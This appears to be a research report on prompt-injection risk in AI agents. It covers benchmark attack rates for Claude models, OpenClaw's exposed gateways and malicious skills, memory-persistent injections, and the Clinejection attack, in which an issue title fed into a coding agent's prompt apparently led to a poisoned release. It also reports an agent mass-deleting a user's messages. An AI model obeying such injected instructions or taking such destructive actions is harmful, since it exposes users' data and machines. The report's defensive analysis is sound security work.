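Opus 5 went from one of the better results to the worst, and the stronger attacker succeeded against it in every scenario even with probes enabled. A low attack rate against one attacker can therefore be a poor predictor of the rate against another. These tests did not include auto mode's second classifier, so they don't show that auto mode would fail in a browser.

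Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it was later tested on. The 90.93% is therefore not a forecast of the rate for real attacks, although real attackers can also practise on the same product using their own accounts.

In Fable 5.1's test, none of the attacks worked in the 2,826 requests that the model answered itself, and all the successful ones came through the fallback to Opus 4.8. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the requests that the hacking classifier diverted, which may have been the most dangerous ones.

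Anthropic also argues that an attack has to defeat auto mode's two layers independently, because one inspects inputs and the other inspects outputs. But an injection that looks like an ordinary part of the user's task might get past both for the same reason, and the EchoLeak attack had already bypassed several separate defenses in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

A live contest against auto mode would be a better test. In earlier cards, Anthropic reported the results of a bug bounty in which participants attacked its latest model directly, but it was still setting up the new bounty when it released Opus 5.

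### The Gray Swan contests and benchmark

Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers to turn the attacks from its public contests into a benchmark. The version in the July card has 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tool use. In each, the attacker tries to cause a harmful action that the user can't reverse, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment.

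Gray Swan removed duplicates and chose 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models. For each model, it estimated the chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in 1, 10 or 15 attempts. With 15 attempts, the chance fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. With a single attempt, it fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. The most resistant model from another company, Muse Spark, was at 16.5% after 15 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%, and a single attempt against it was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5.

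People developed the benchmark's attacks by adapting them to real models, but the benchmark itself is static, so it becomes less informative over time. Anthropic had stopped reporting Gray Swan's previous benchmark because Claude models were scoring near the maximum, so its scores no longer distinguished between them.

By September, the new benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, and Fable 5's from 2.8% to 6.5%. Fallbacks were now included, but they made little difference on this benchmark, so the new attacks probably explain most of the rise. Both rates more than doubled but their order stayed the same, which suggests the benchmark is better for ranking models than for measuring absolute risk. Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0%.

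Comparisons between companies need more care. A model that contestants attacked will usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, because they tailored some attacks to it. Anthropic noted this problem for Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, and in September left out every model that had been a target in the contests. Gray Swan tested Claude without its injection safeguards and, as far as Anthropic knows, tested rival models through their public services, which may have had extra protection. This should favour the rivals, yet their lowest attack rate in September was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%.

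OpenAI's card, published later that month, reports an attack rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a set of Gray Swan attacks that is nearly the same size as this one and probably overlaps heavily with it. If so, Claude's rate was still much lower, but OpenAI had closed much of the gap since GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The forged click in Claude for Chrome

In July 2026, the month of the Opus 5 card, security researchers at Manifold reported that another browser extension could forge a user's click in Claude for Chrome. If Claude for Chrome treats the forged click as the user's, whoever forged it can act with the user's authority. This attack doesn't depend on hidden text that fools the model.

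Anthropic's 129 scenarios could not have revealed this flaw, because they tested what happens when the model reads a malicious page, whereas the attacker in Manifold's case is a neighbouring program. A perfect score on those scenarios does not rule out a serious weakness to attacks from other programs.

A malicious page can reach anyone whose agent visits it, so it is a more common risk than a forged click, which requires a hostile extension in the victim's browser. Such an extension may already be able to do a lot of harm without Claude. Claude adds to the possible harm if it can reach accounts or take actions that the hostile extension has no permission for.

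Someone using Opus 5 with auto mode is much better protected against known injections than users of the August 2025 preview were. But the claim that Opus 5 may have solved browser injection is too strong, because auto mode stopped a fixed set of attacks that nobody had adapted to it, and page content is only one way to take over a browser agent.

Manifold's flaw, like the hole in Lockdown Mode's page previews, has to be fixed outside the model. The extension has to verify that a click came from the user.

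### What other developers disclose

VentureBeat praised Anthropic for quantifying a risk that developers had seldom measured, with attack rates broken down by surface, number of attempts and safeguards. Other large developers also publish useful evidence, but less of it describes the products that customers buy.

| Developer | What it has published | What a buyer would still want |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rates by surface, per attempt and per scenario, with and without safeguards | How often the safeguards block legitimate actions |
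| OpenAI | Average resistance to its own attacker, and a Gray Swan result for 15 attempts | A rate for its browser agent |
| Google | Research papers with adaptive attacks on Gemini models | Rates for Gemini in Gmail and Docs with all defences on |
| Microsoft | Detailed accounts of its defences, and data from a public contest | Rates for Copilot |

More disclosure can make a company look worse. Opus 4.6's 78.6% is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts on the hardest surface, while GPT-6 Astra's 99.79% resistance to indirect injections is an average over single responses. A buyer who compared the two figures directly might wrongly conclude that Claude was far less secure. On the Gray Swan benchmark, where the two companies' models face similar attacks, Claude does better.

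This gives companies a reason to publish only flattering averages. Anthropic's cards do disclose some unflattering facts, including the 90.93% result, the corrected error and the fallback problem. But Anthropic chooses which surfaces to test, which attackers to use and when to replace a test. It also leaves out a result that many customers need. The browser tables give attack rates with no safeguards and with auto mode, but not with probes alone. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, always runs probes, so probes alone are what its users have when auto mode is off.

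### Whether the figures can guide a buyer

The figures are most useful for choosing between configurations that Anthropic tested side by side. Against the stronger Shade, probes cut the attack success rate from 56.87% to 12.80% on Fable 5.1, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% on Sonnet 5. A company that runs Fable 5.1 as a coding agent therefore has a strong reason to turn probes on. For a browser agent, the case for auto mode is even stronger if it doesn't block too much legitimate work, which the company would have to measure itself.

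The published rates are much less useful for estimating losses. If a company builds its own email assistant on Claude, the assistant's tools, permissions and incoming mail will differ from those in any of Anthropic's scenarios, and Anthropic's product safeguards may not cover it. Unless the company has confirmed that they do, it should start from the rates measured without safeguards. It should also find out which model will answer when a classifier is triggered, because an attacker needs to beat only the weakest model that handles the mail.

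Before signing with any supplier, the buyer should also ask whether the attacker in the supplier's tests was able to practise against the safeguards being sold.

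## OpenClaw: mass adoption before security review

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through ordinary chat apps. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. It went viral in late January 2026, when few researchers had examined its security, and users had no supplier to ask for test results.

In early January 2026 the project was called Clawdbot, a name Steinberger dropped after Anthropic raised trademark concerns. Using the project's own files, Willison (2026) dates the change to Moltbot to 27 January and the change to OpenClaw to 30 January. Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* reports that by mid-February the project had 200,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, and 3,400 proposed code changes awaiting a decision. It also says very few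 people were auditing the code. Fort's company, AISLE, sells such audits, and its AI system had found 15 flaws in a couple of weeks.

### What the design assumed

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw's design as of February. A program called the gateway runs on the user's machine and connects to apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and iMessage. When a message arrives, the gateway combines it with the chat history and a list of permitted tools and sends everything to a language model. The agent can then run commands and programs on the machine. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, OpenClaw needs access to the user's files, passwords and browser cookies to work as intended.

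This design is reasonable if only the owner can reach the gateway and only the owner gives the agent instructions. Sources disagree on whether the first condition holds by default. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the gateway by default accepts connections only from the same machine. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports the opposite, citing the security-rating company SecurityScorecard. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026) checked the code and found that both are partly right. An ordinary installation accepts only local connections, but the supplied configuration for Docker, a software-packaging system common on rented servers, opens the gateway to the network.

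The second condition fails as soon as the agent reads an email or a web page, because a stranger may have written it. OpenClaw therefore had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, plus the ability to run commands. It could also do damage without an attacker. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, was trying out OpenClaw when it suddenly began mass-deleting her messages.

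### MITRE's four cases

MITRE is a US non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. On 9 February, MITRE (2026) published a rapid investigation of four OpenClaw cases from roughly the previous two weeks. Security researchers were behind all four, so the cases show what attackers could have done.

In the first case, a researcher found hundreds of control panels open to the internet. The researcher could read OpenClaw's configuration file, which held the credentials for connected services. The researcher could also chat with the agent and get it to run commands with full administrator rights inside its container, an isolated part of the machine. According to Enterprise Security Tech, panels ended up online because users opened them to every network, worked around browser warnings, or put another server in front that bypassed the safeguards. OpenClaw also accepted one-character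 passwords.

The second case involved a malicious skill, OpenClaw's term for an add-on. Skills are mainly written instructions that tell the agent how to do a task, and users share them on the site ClawHub. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to Adversa AI's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026). Researchers published a skill with a hidden prompt that could run any code on the user's machine. They also exploited weaknesses in the site to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached over 4,000 downloads within an hour.

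Criminals were doing the same. Fortune (2026) reports that 14 fake skills posing as cryptocurrency trading tools appeared within days. Users did not always choose their skills themselves, since the second most downloaded skill let agents find and add others on their own (*VeriGrey*, 2026).

The third case was a flaw in the gateway, CVE-2026-25253, with a CVSS score of 8.8. If a victim clicked a malicious link, their browser sent the gateway's access token to the attacker, who could then turn off confirmation requests, leave the container and run commands on the machine itself. According to GitLab's advisory, this worked even if the gateway accepted only local connections, the safer default, because the victim's own browser made the connection. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, in an assessment attached to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), rated the technical impact as total and recorded a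 proof of concept but no real attacks. The maintainers released a fix on 29 January, less than 24 hours after the report, according to the security vendor Admin By Request.

In the last case, an indirect prompt injection, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page that made the agent run a program. The program added instructions to the agent's future system prompts, so an attacker could keep sending the agent commands. MITRE traces the persistence to OpenClaw's memory, which stored web text, the user's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no trust level or expiry date. FIDES labels information to avoid this mixing.

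Better resistance to prompt injection would have helped with the web page and perhaps the skill. It would have done nothing about the stolen token, and little about an exposed panel where an intruder could read the credentials directly.

### Why counts of exposed installations differ

Several companies scanned the internet for OpenClaw's control panel. Modat started from machines that announced themselves on the network and found that few were publicly reachable. The security company Bitsight reached a larger count, according to Cruz in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. SecurityScorecard describes its scan in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. CyberDesserts (2026) compares SecurityScorecard's later peak with a new search of Censys data in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*.

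| Date (2026) | Source | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Modat | Machines announcing OpenClaw, then a check of whether the panel opened | 1,487 announced, 88 reachable |
| 31 January | Censys | Web pages with the panel's title | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Installations Bitsight observed over the whole period | Over 30,000 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | The panel's icon, certificates and domain records | 28,663 addresses, 40,214 installations |
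| February peak | CyberDesserts, citing SecurityScorecard | Continuing scan, identifying the software from its responses | 135,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, using Censys | Recent responses identified as OpenClaw on four ports | 63,070 |

The counts differ partly because the number really grew, with Censys seeing it rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. They also use different units, and one internet address can host several installations. The methods miss different installations too, because Censys' January search used only the two older names, while the March search would have missed any installation on an unusual port.

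Even the same search engine can give very different totals. Claw Times, summarising a VentureBeat interview, reports that an executive at Cato Networks read a total of almost 500,000 from a live Censys search at the RSAC 2026 conference. That figure is hard to reconcile with 63,070 and is weak evidence without the query that produced it.

Censys found that most exposed panels still required a token for access, although a very short password would have offered little protection. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 of the 40,214 installations it counted, or 32%, as vulnerable to full takeover. SiliconANGLE also reports a figure of 63% from the same research, but this matches neither the number of installations nor the number of addresses.

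The scans also did not cover copies on home computers that accepted only local connections. CVE-2026-25253 affected those copies too, so the number of people at risk from it was probably larger than any count of exposed panels from the same week.

### Fixes and the scanning of add-ons

The maintainers responded quickly. *OpenClaw Security Evolution*, a post on a personal blog, counts over 40 flaws patched in the first half of February. It also reports that the project recruited a security adviser and began scanning skills with VirusTotal, which combines many malware scanners. Steinberger writes in OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* that the project received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April. The maintainers published 535 and rejected 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 labelled critical.

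Steinberger blames the rejected reports on people chasing credit, often by reporting intended behavior such as an agent's ability to run commands. That is plausible, but 535 published reports in 110 days is still nearly five a day. The maintainers also judge validity by their own trust model, so they don't count behavior the design permits as a flaw.

Claw Times points out that OpenClaw has no central way to update every copy, so a fix helps only the users who install it. In SecurityScorecard's February scan, 78% of the panels still had one of the two older names, so most had probably missed the January fixes.

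Scanning skills proved harder than patching code. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied the 65,175 skills listed on ClawHub in June. By then, ClawHub used three scanners: a language model, a program that analyses a skill's files without running them, and VirusTotal. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked.

To find out which scanners were right, two reviewers labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The language model caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, VirusTotal 25% and the file analysis 22%. The reviewers would have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These percentages are weighted for how the sample was drawn. They apply to a pool of 276 older skills whose files Xiong and Zhang could match exactly, not to the whole site. A flag meant that a skill deserved human review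 and did not imply that it was malicious.

Stricter scanning risks flagging more legitimate skills. Steinberger says that in a single month the team handled around 460 appeals from authors whose skills the scanners had wrongly marked as suspicious. Malicious skills also kept appearing. In late June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several more, including two that stole data from Macs.

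### Bans, official warnings and whether use fell

Some companies banned OpenClaw before they had investigated it. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a Wired report in which Jason Grad, who runs a startup, told his 20 employees to keep it off company hardware and away from work accounts. A Meta executive told staff they could lose their jobs for putting it on work laptops. The research firm Gartner advised businesses to block it immediately, according to *Known Vulnerabilities* on ClawDocs, an unofficial documentation site.

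CyberDesserts reports that on 11 March Chinese authorities barred state-run companies and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices, and told bank employees to declare any existing copies. Meanwhile, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built on OpenClaw. Belgium's Centre for Cybersecurity reportedly issued a national advisory about CVE-2026-25253, but this report's only source for that is Intelligibberish's *One Click, Full Compromise*, which is weak.

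CyberDesserts calculates that exposure fell by about 53% between the February peak and 31 March. The February and March figures come from different scanners, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Exposure is also a poor measure of use, because an owner who closes the panel to the internet no longer appears in the scan but can keep using the agent with the same permissions.

Xiong and Zhang provide better evidence that the boom slowed. More of the skills listed in June dated from March than from any other month, and code changes to OpenClaw fell from 16,832 in May to 7,124 in June. ClawHub still grew from 65,175 skills to 68,096 between late June and mid-July. These figures measure activity by developers and skill authors, so they don't show whether fewer people were using the agent.

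### OpenClaw in late 2026

OpenClaw's development continued after the boom. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and OpenAI supports the project through a foundation. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a major new version released at the end of August. This version stores records of the agent's sessions in a database, a change the maintainers had planned partly for security because it reduces the agent's need for access to loose files. It also adds shared cloud sessions, which make permissions between users more important.

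An audit by the security company Trail of Bits identified those permissions as one of the weak points. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's September announcement, lists 24 confirmed flaws. Two were high-severity and none were critical, and the maintainers fixed every one that needed action. Some arose because permissions did not carry through multi-step requests, or because an agent kept its access after someone revoked it. The audit came about ten months after the first release.

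Even after the fixes, the default settings give the agent a lot of freedom. ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026) summarises a September test in which the gateway accepted only local connections, but the agent could run commands without approval. In October the same tester found that the agent could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder, according to ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026). OpenClaw's built-in security check did warn that the sandbox was off. One person's tests on a Mac cannot represent every installation.

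Turning approvals on only partly solves the problem. OpenClaw's *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading* acknowledges that approval requests arrive faster than anyone can read them, and that users then switch them off. The maintainers are experimenting with asking less often, when a command doesn't seem to fit the task, but they decline to promise "risk-free agents". In November, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) still described the agent as very useful but a major security challenge for companies.

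### Whether users accepted the risk

Steinberger defends OpenClaw by saying that it began as an experiment on his own Mac, that many people loudly called it insecure, and that others "used it anyway, loved it". He says that nothing able to run tools, hold credentials and install plugins is safe by default. OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent, and groups should give each person a separate agent and turn on the sandbox. *Agents of Chaos* describes a study in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Steinberger objects that the researchers had disabled OpenClaw's guardrails and that headlines left this out.

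Palo Alto Networks replies that security cannot be an afterthought in an agent with this much access. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told 404 Media that there will always be a trade-off between what an agent can do and how risky it is. He wants better permissions and isolation to limit the damage from a break-in, and advises users not to give an agent access just because it is convenient.

Steinberger's argument works well for a hobbyist who runs OpenClaw on a spare computer with new accounts, but less well for someone who connects a real mailbox. Strangers' text can still enter the prompt when the only user is trusted, and an owner who followed the advice to stay local could still lose control of the machine through CVE-2026-25253. The owner also can't consent for the employer whose files are on the laptop, or for the people whose messages are in the mailbox.

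### The Cline release that installed OpenClaw

Some people had OpenClaw installed without choosing it. On 17 February, someone published a tampered version of the command-line edition of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, and anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw. The release stayed up for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected, and that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

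The likely starting point was another agent, which Cline's maintainers had set up in December 2025 to respond to new issues, the public bug reports and requests on the project's GitHub page. It ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the issue's title was inserted directly into its prompt. The agent could run commands, edit files and browse the web, although answering an issue requires little more than reading files and posting a reply.

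The agent had limited access to GitHub, but Cline had not properly isolated the agent's job from the one that published nightly test versions, and the credentials for test versions could also publish ordinary releases. When Khan tried an injection on a copy of the project, the agent followed the injected instructions every time, although the same model had resisted most attacks in Anthropic's browser tests.

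Khan reported the problem on 1 January and tried several more times to reach Cline. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent that day and said it had replaced its credentials. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold credentials that still worked, and Khan told Cline. Cline replied that it had revoked all of them. It later admitted that it had deleted the wrong token, and that someone had used the exposed one to publish the tampered release.

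Cline's messages and the maintainers' advisory in OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) confirm that the attacker used a compromised publishing token, but not how the attacker got it. Khan found signs that someone had interfered with the nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February. He considers the issue-answering agent the most obvious route, but could not confirm it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* presents that route as settled, though the first-hand evidence does not establish it.

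The tampered version differed from the previous one only in the instruction to install OpenClaw. An attacker could have used the same token to publish malware. Khan recommended that Cline remove the agent's ability to run commands or change files, and use separate credentials for test versions. With those limits, an issue containing an injected prompt might still have made the agent give a bad reply, but the attacker would have had no obvious way to tamper with a release.

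## Why companies underfund security testing

Cline's maintainers could have removed their agent's unnecessary permissions at almost no cost in January, when Khan first wrote to them. Thorough testing is far more expensive, because skilled people have to do much of it and repeat it after every major change. Surveys suggest that many companies skip it or leave serious findings unfixed. Carelessness explains some of this, but a company that weighs the costs and benefits carefully may also test less than its users would want, because buyers can't see how secure a product is and other people bear much of the loss when it fails.

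### What surveys show about testing and repair

The broadest recent survey is the *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), which the World Economic Forum wrote with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services. According to AB magazine (2026), the survey sampled 804 executives, academics, and civil-society and public-sector security leaders from 92 countries.

Two other sources, IBM and Cobalt, sell security products. IBM studies organisations that have had a data breach, and ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* summarises the 2025 edition of this research. Cobalt sells penetration tests, in which hired testers attack a client's systems. Business Wire's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* gives Cobalt's 2025 results, and the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 Cobalt tests at nearly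 3,000 organisations.

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined the code of 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 GitHub stars.

| Source | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 804 leaders | Has a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment | 64%, up from 37% a year earlier |
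| World Economic Forum | 804 leaders | Reviews AI tools periodically, not just once | 40% |
| ASIS International, on IBM | 600 organisations | Does adversarial testing of its AI models | Under 25% |
| Business Wire, on Cobalt | Firms with generative AI applications | Ran a penetration test on them in the past year | 95% |
| Cyentia Institute | Cobalt's tests | High-risk AI findings that clients fixed | 38%, up from 21% a year earlier |
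| Dai and colleagues | 157 open-source agents | Contains tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks | 5% |

The 95% and "under 25%" figures, both from 2025, seem to contradict each other because Cobalt and IBM surveyed different groups and asked about different things. A penetration test of a web application that contains a model may not include any prompt injection attempts.

Senior people may also give overly favourable answers. In Cobalt's 2026 survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. The World Economic Forum's respondents also included executives, and the "process" they reported could be anything from a supplier questionnaire to weeks of red-teaming.

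Cobalt's figures on repairs are better evidence because they come from test records, although the company benefits from alarming results. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reports that testers rated 32% of AI findings high-risk, compared with 12% of all findings. Clients fixed a smaller share of high-risk findings in AI tests than in any other type of test. Neglect explains only part of this, because prompt injection has no complete fix and a company that rents its model usually can't retrain it, though it can still reduce the agent's permissions.

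IBM's 2026 study covers 602 breached organisations. According to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, 92% of those with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. That leaves 8% with such controls, compared with 40% of the whole sample. The gap suggests that the controls help, but Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* notes that the study does not establish causes. An organisation that has just had an AI breach is also more likely to conclude that its controls were not "proper".

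Dai and colleagues found ordinary software tests in 137 of the 157 open-source projects and some kind of security or safety test in 95. Only eight had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. Most of the projects had rules requiring approval for risky actions, so developers often build a defence without publishing a test of whether an injection can get past it. Some developers may test privately, since the sample includes agents from Google and OpenAI.

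For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents that were in use or in pilot trials. The teams put quality and correctness ahead of security, although 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data. Many teams expected design choices to keep them safe, such as giving the agent read-only access or offering it only to employees. Read-only access is a sensible choice, but limiting use to employees is weak protection for an agent that reads outside email, as EchoLeak showed. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional contacts, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

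### Buyers cannot see what they are paying for

The security researcher Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that buyers who can't recognise secure software won't pay extra for it, so suppliers can't recover what they spend on making it secure. He was applying an argument from the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which describes what happens when sellers know more than buyers. Buyers of used cars can't tell a good car from a bad one, or lemon, so they offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars find the offer too low and withdraw. The average car on sale gets worse, and buyers lower their offers again.

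Suppose, with invented figures, that customers would pay $50 a year for an email assistant they knew to be well tested and $30 for an untested one. Testing costs the supplier $10 per customer. If customers can't tell the two apart and believe that half of all assistants are tested, they will pay $40 for either. A supplier that tests keeps $30 and one that doesn't keeps $40, so suppliers stop testing and the price falls to $30. If customers could check, a supplier that tested would keep $40, which is $10 more than one that didn't.

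Survey results from Cobalt, which sells security testing, fit this account. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*, reports that 75% of organisations ranked third-party software as a top risk, yet 86% deployed suppliers' tools without proof of security testing. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) notes that companies often keep their red-teaming confidential, so buyers may have trouble getting such proof. Buyers also struggle to compare the attack success rates that suppliers do publish, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

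Buyers do care about security. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) cites a survey in which 62% of organisations named security and risk as the main barrier to wider use of agents, ahead of technical limitations and regulation. A supplier that could prove its agent was secure would probably win customers. Akerlof's argument still applies, because it requires only that buyers can't verify what a seller tells them.

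The market for AI assistants is worse in one respect than the market for used cars, because a car's owner usually knows its faults, while a supplier that hasn't tested its assistant doesn't know how often prompt injection works against it. The supplier may also prefer not to know what testing would reveal.

*Organization Matters* gives an example from interviews with 17 practitioners in China who worked mostly on harmful content. One tester's team broke into the systems behind a weather-prediction product and found a flaw in its architecture that the defenders couldn't fix. Because managers wanted the defenders to win, they ordered the testers to stop. Eleven of the 17 practitioners said that red-teaming began only after developers had built the software, when serious flaws are most expensive to fix.

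### Other people bear much of the loss

Anderson used cash machines to examine who pays when security fails. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, an American bank had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks became careless and suffered more fraud. American banks spent less on security but used the money more effectively, because they would bear the losses if their security failed.

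When an assistant leaks the contents of a customer's mailbox, the losses fall on that customer and everyone who wrote to them. The supplier may lose some sales and pay for the repair. Suppliers can also use their terms of service to pass risk on to customers, as OpenAI does by excluding its "Elevated Risk" features from its standard warranties.

In another invented example, a supplier can spend $2 million on a year of testing and repairs, which would cut the chance of a $100 million loss from 10% to 4%. The supplier would bear a fifth of that loss, and its customers and their correspondents would bear the rest.

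| | Everyone together | The supplier alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without testing | $10 million | $2 million |
| Expected loss with testing | $4 million | $0.8 million |
| Reduction in expected loss | $6 million | $1.2 million |
| Cost of testing | $2 million | $2 million |
| Net result | $4 million gained | $0.8 million lost |

If security testing costs $2 million and prevents $6 million in losses, but the supplier would bear only $1.2 million of those losses, the supplier won't pay for the testing. It would pay if it bore more than a third of the losses, or $2 million. Laws and insurance can change its share. The supplier would also pay if testing cost less than $1.2 million, which is one reason free tools like PyRIT and garak are valuable.

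### How much is worth spending: the Gordon-Loeb model

The best-known model of security spending comes from the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, who published it in 2002. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) restates it. An attack occurs with probability p, succeeds with probability v and costs the company ℓ, so the expected loss is L = vpℓ. Spending an amount z on extra security lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v). The company chooses the z that gives the largest value of

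[v − S(z, v)]pℓ − z,

which is the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends. Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar helps less than the one before. For two families of the function S, they showed that the best z is never more than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%.

The 1/e figure is easy to derive for one of the two families, in which each additional dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so that S = v·e^(−kz) for some constant k. The company should keep spending until another dollar saves it exactly a dollar, which happens at z = ln(kL)/k. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(kL)/(kL), which reaches its maximum of 1/e when kL = e.

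In the example above, $2 million of testing removed 60% of the risk, which makes k about 0.46 per million dollars. With an expected loss of $10 million, society does best to spend about $3.3 million on testing. The supplier's expected loss is only $2 million, so even the first dollar of testing would save it only about 92 cents, and it does best to spend nothing.

The 37% is a ceiling on all additional security spending, not just testing, and the optimum is sometimes much lower. A company that counts only its own losses will set the ceiling too low, in this case at $0.74 million instead of $3.7 million. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes a 2015 extension by Gordon and colleagues that includes harm to others, which can justify additional spending of up to 37% of that harm.

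*SECAdvisor* (2023) mentions a published counterexample in which the model's ceiling fails for a different function S, and notes that the model's inputs are hard to estimate for a real company. For prompt injection, v and S are particularly uncertain, because a static test can greatly underestimate both.

Gordon and Loeb also leave out the attacker's response. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who decides how much to invest, and finds that a rational defender may spend as much as the entire potential loss. The investment recommended under the original model is too low over wide ranges of initial vulnerability. This is a serious objection for language model applications because adaptive attacks work well against them.

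The model implies that a company should often concentrate on moderately vulnerable systems, because money spent on the most vulnerable ones may achieve too little. This reasoning fits prompt injection well. If an agent remains easy to fool after repeated training and filtering, its developer may do better to remove the agent's access to confidential files than to pay for more training and filtering.

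### Tests of a changing model go out of date

Gordon and Loeb treat the risk as constant, but suppliers replace language models every few months and sometimes change them without notice. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), which combines a survey with 20 interviews at 12 organisations, found that teams building software-engineering agents faced regressions when the underlying model changed. They also had trouble getting reliable results from their evaluations. Pan and colleagues found that newer models could break working agents, so some teams kept an old model running alongside the new one.

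A test is worth less if its results soon become outdated. If the $2 million of testing in the example protects users for only half the year before a new model makes the results unreliable, the reduction in expected loss falls from $6 million to $3 million. Testing is still worthwhile for society, but the supplier would pay for it only if it bore at least two-thirds of the loss.

A company may also prefer to wait for a more secure model. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard, 2021) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to several periods and shows that an expected technological shift can lower the best level of spending today. A company that expects the next model to resist injections much better, as Claude Opus 5 did compared with Opus 4.8, has a reason to postpone expensive work on the current one. But waiting leaves data exposed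 in the meantime, and the next model may resist injections less well. There is also much less reason to postpone deterministic limits, because they still work after the model changes.

### Evidence that competition shortened testing

Anderson argued that the first company to win customers in a software market often keeps them, so it makes commercial sense to release a product early and improve its security later. The most direct evidence of this in AI comes from people who worked at OpenAI, though it mostly concerns tests for dangerous capabilities rather than for prompt injection.

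In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, citing three people, that OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to hurry its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The testers fitted the work into a week, and the company had sent invitations to a launch party before testing began. A member of the testing team said that a week was enough but that the timing had been "squeezed" and this was "not the best way to do it". OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised more time in future. It had also prepared an earlier, already tested version of the model to release if the results were alarming.

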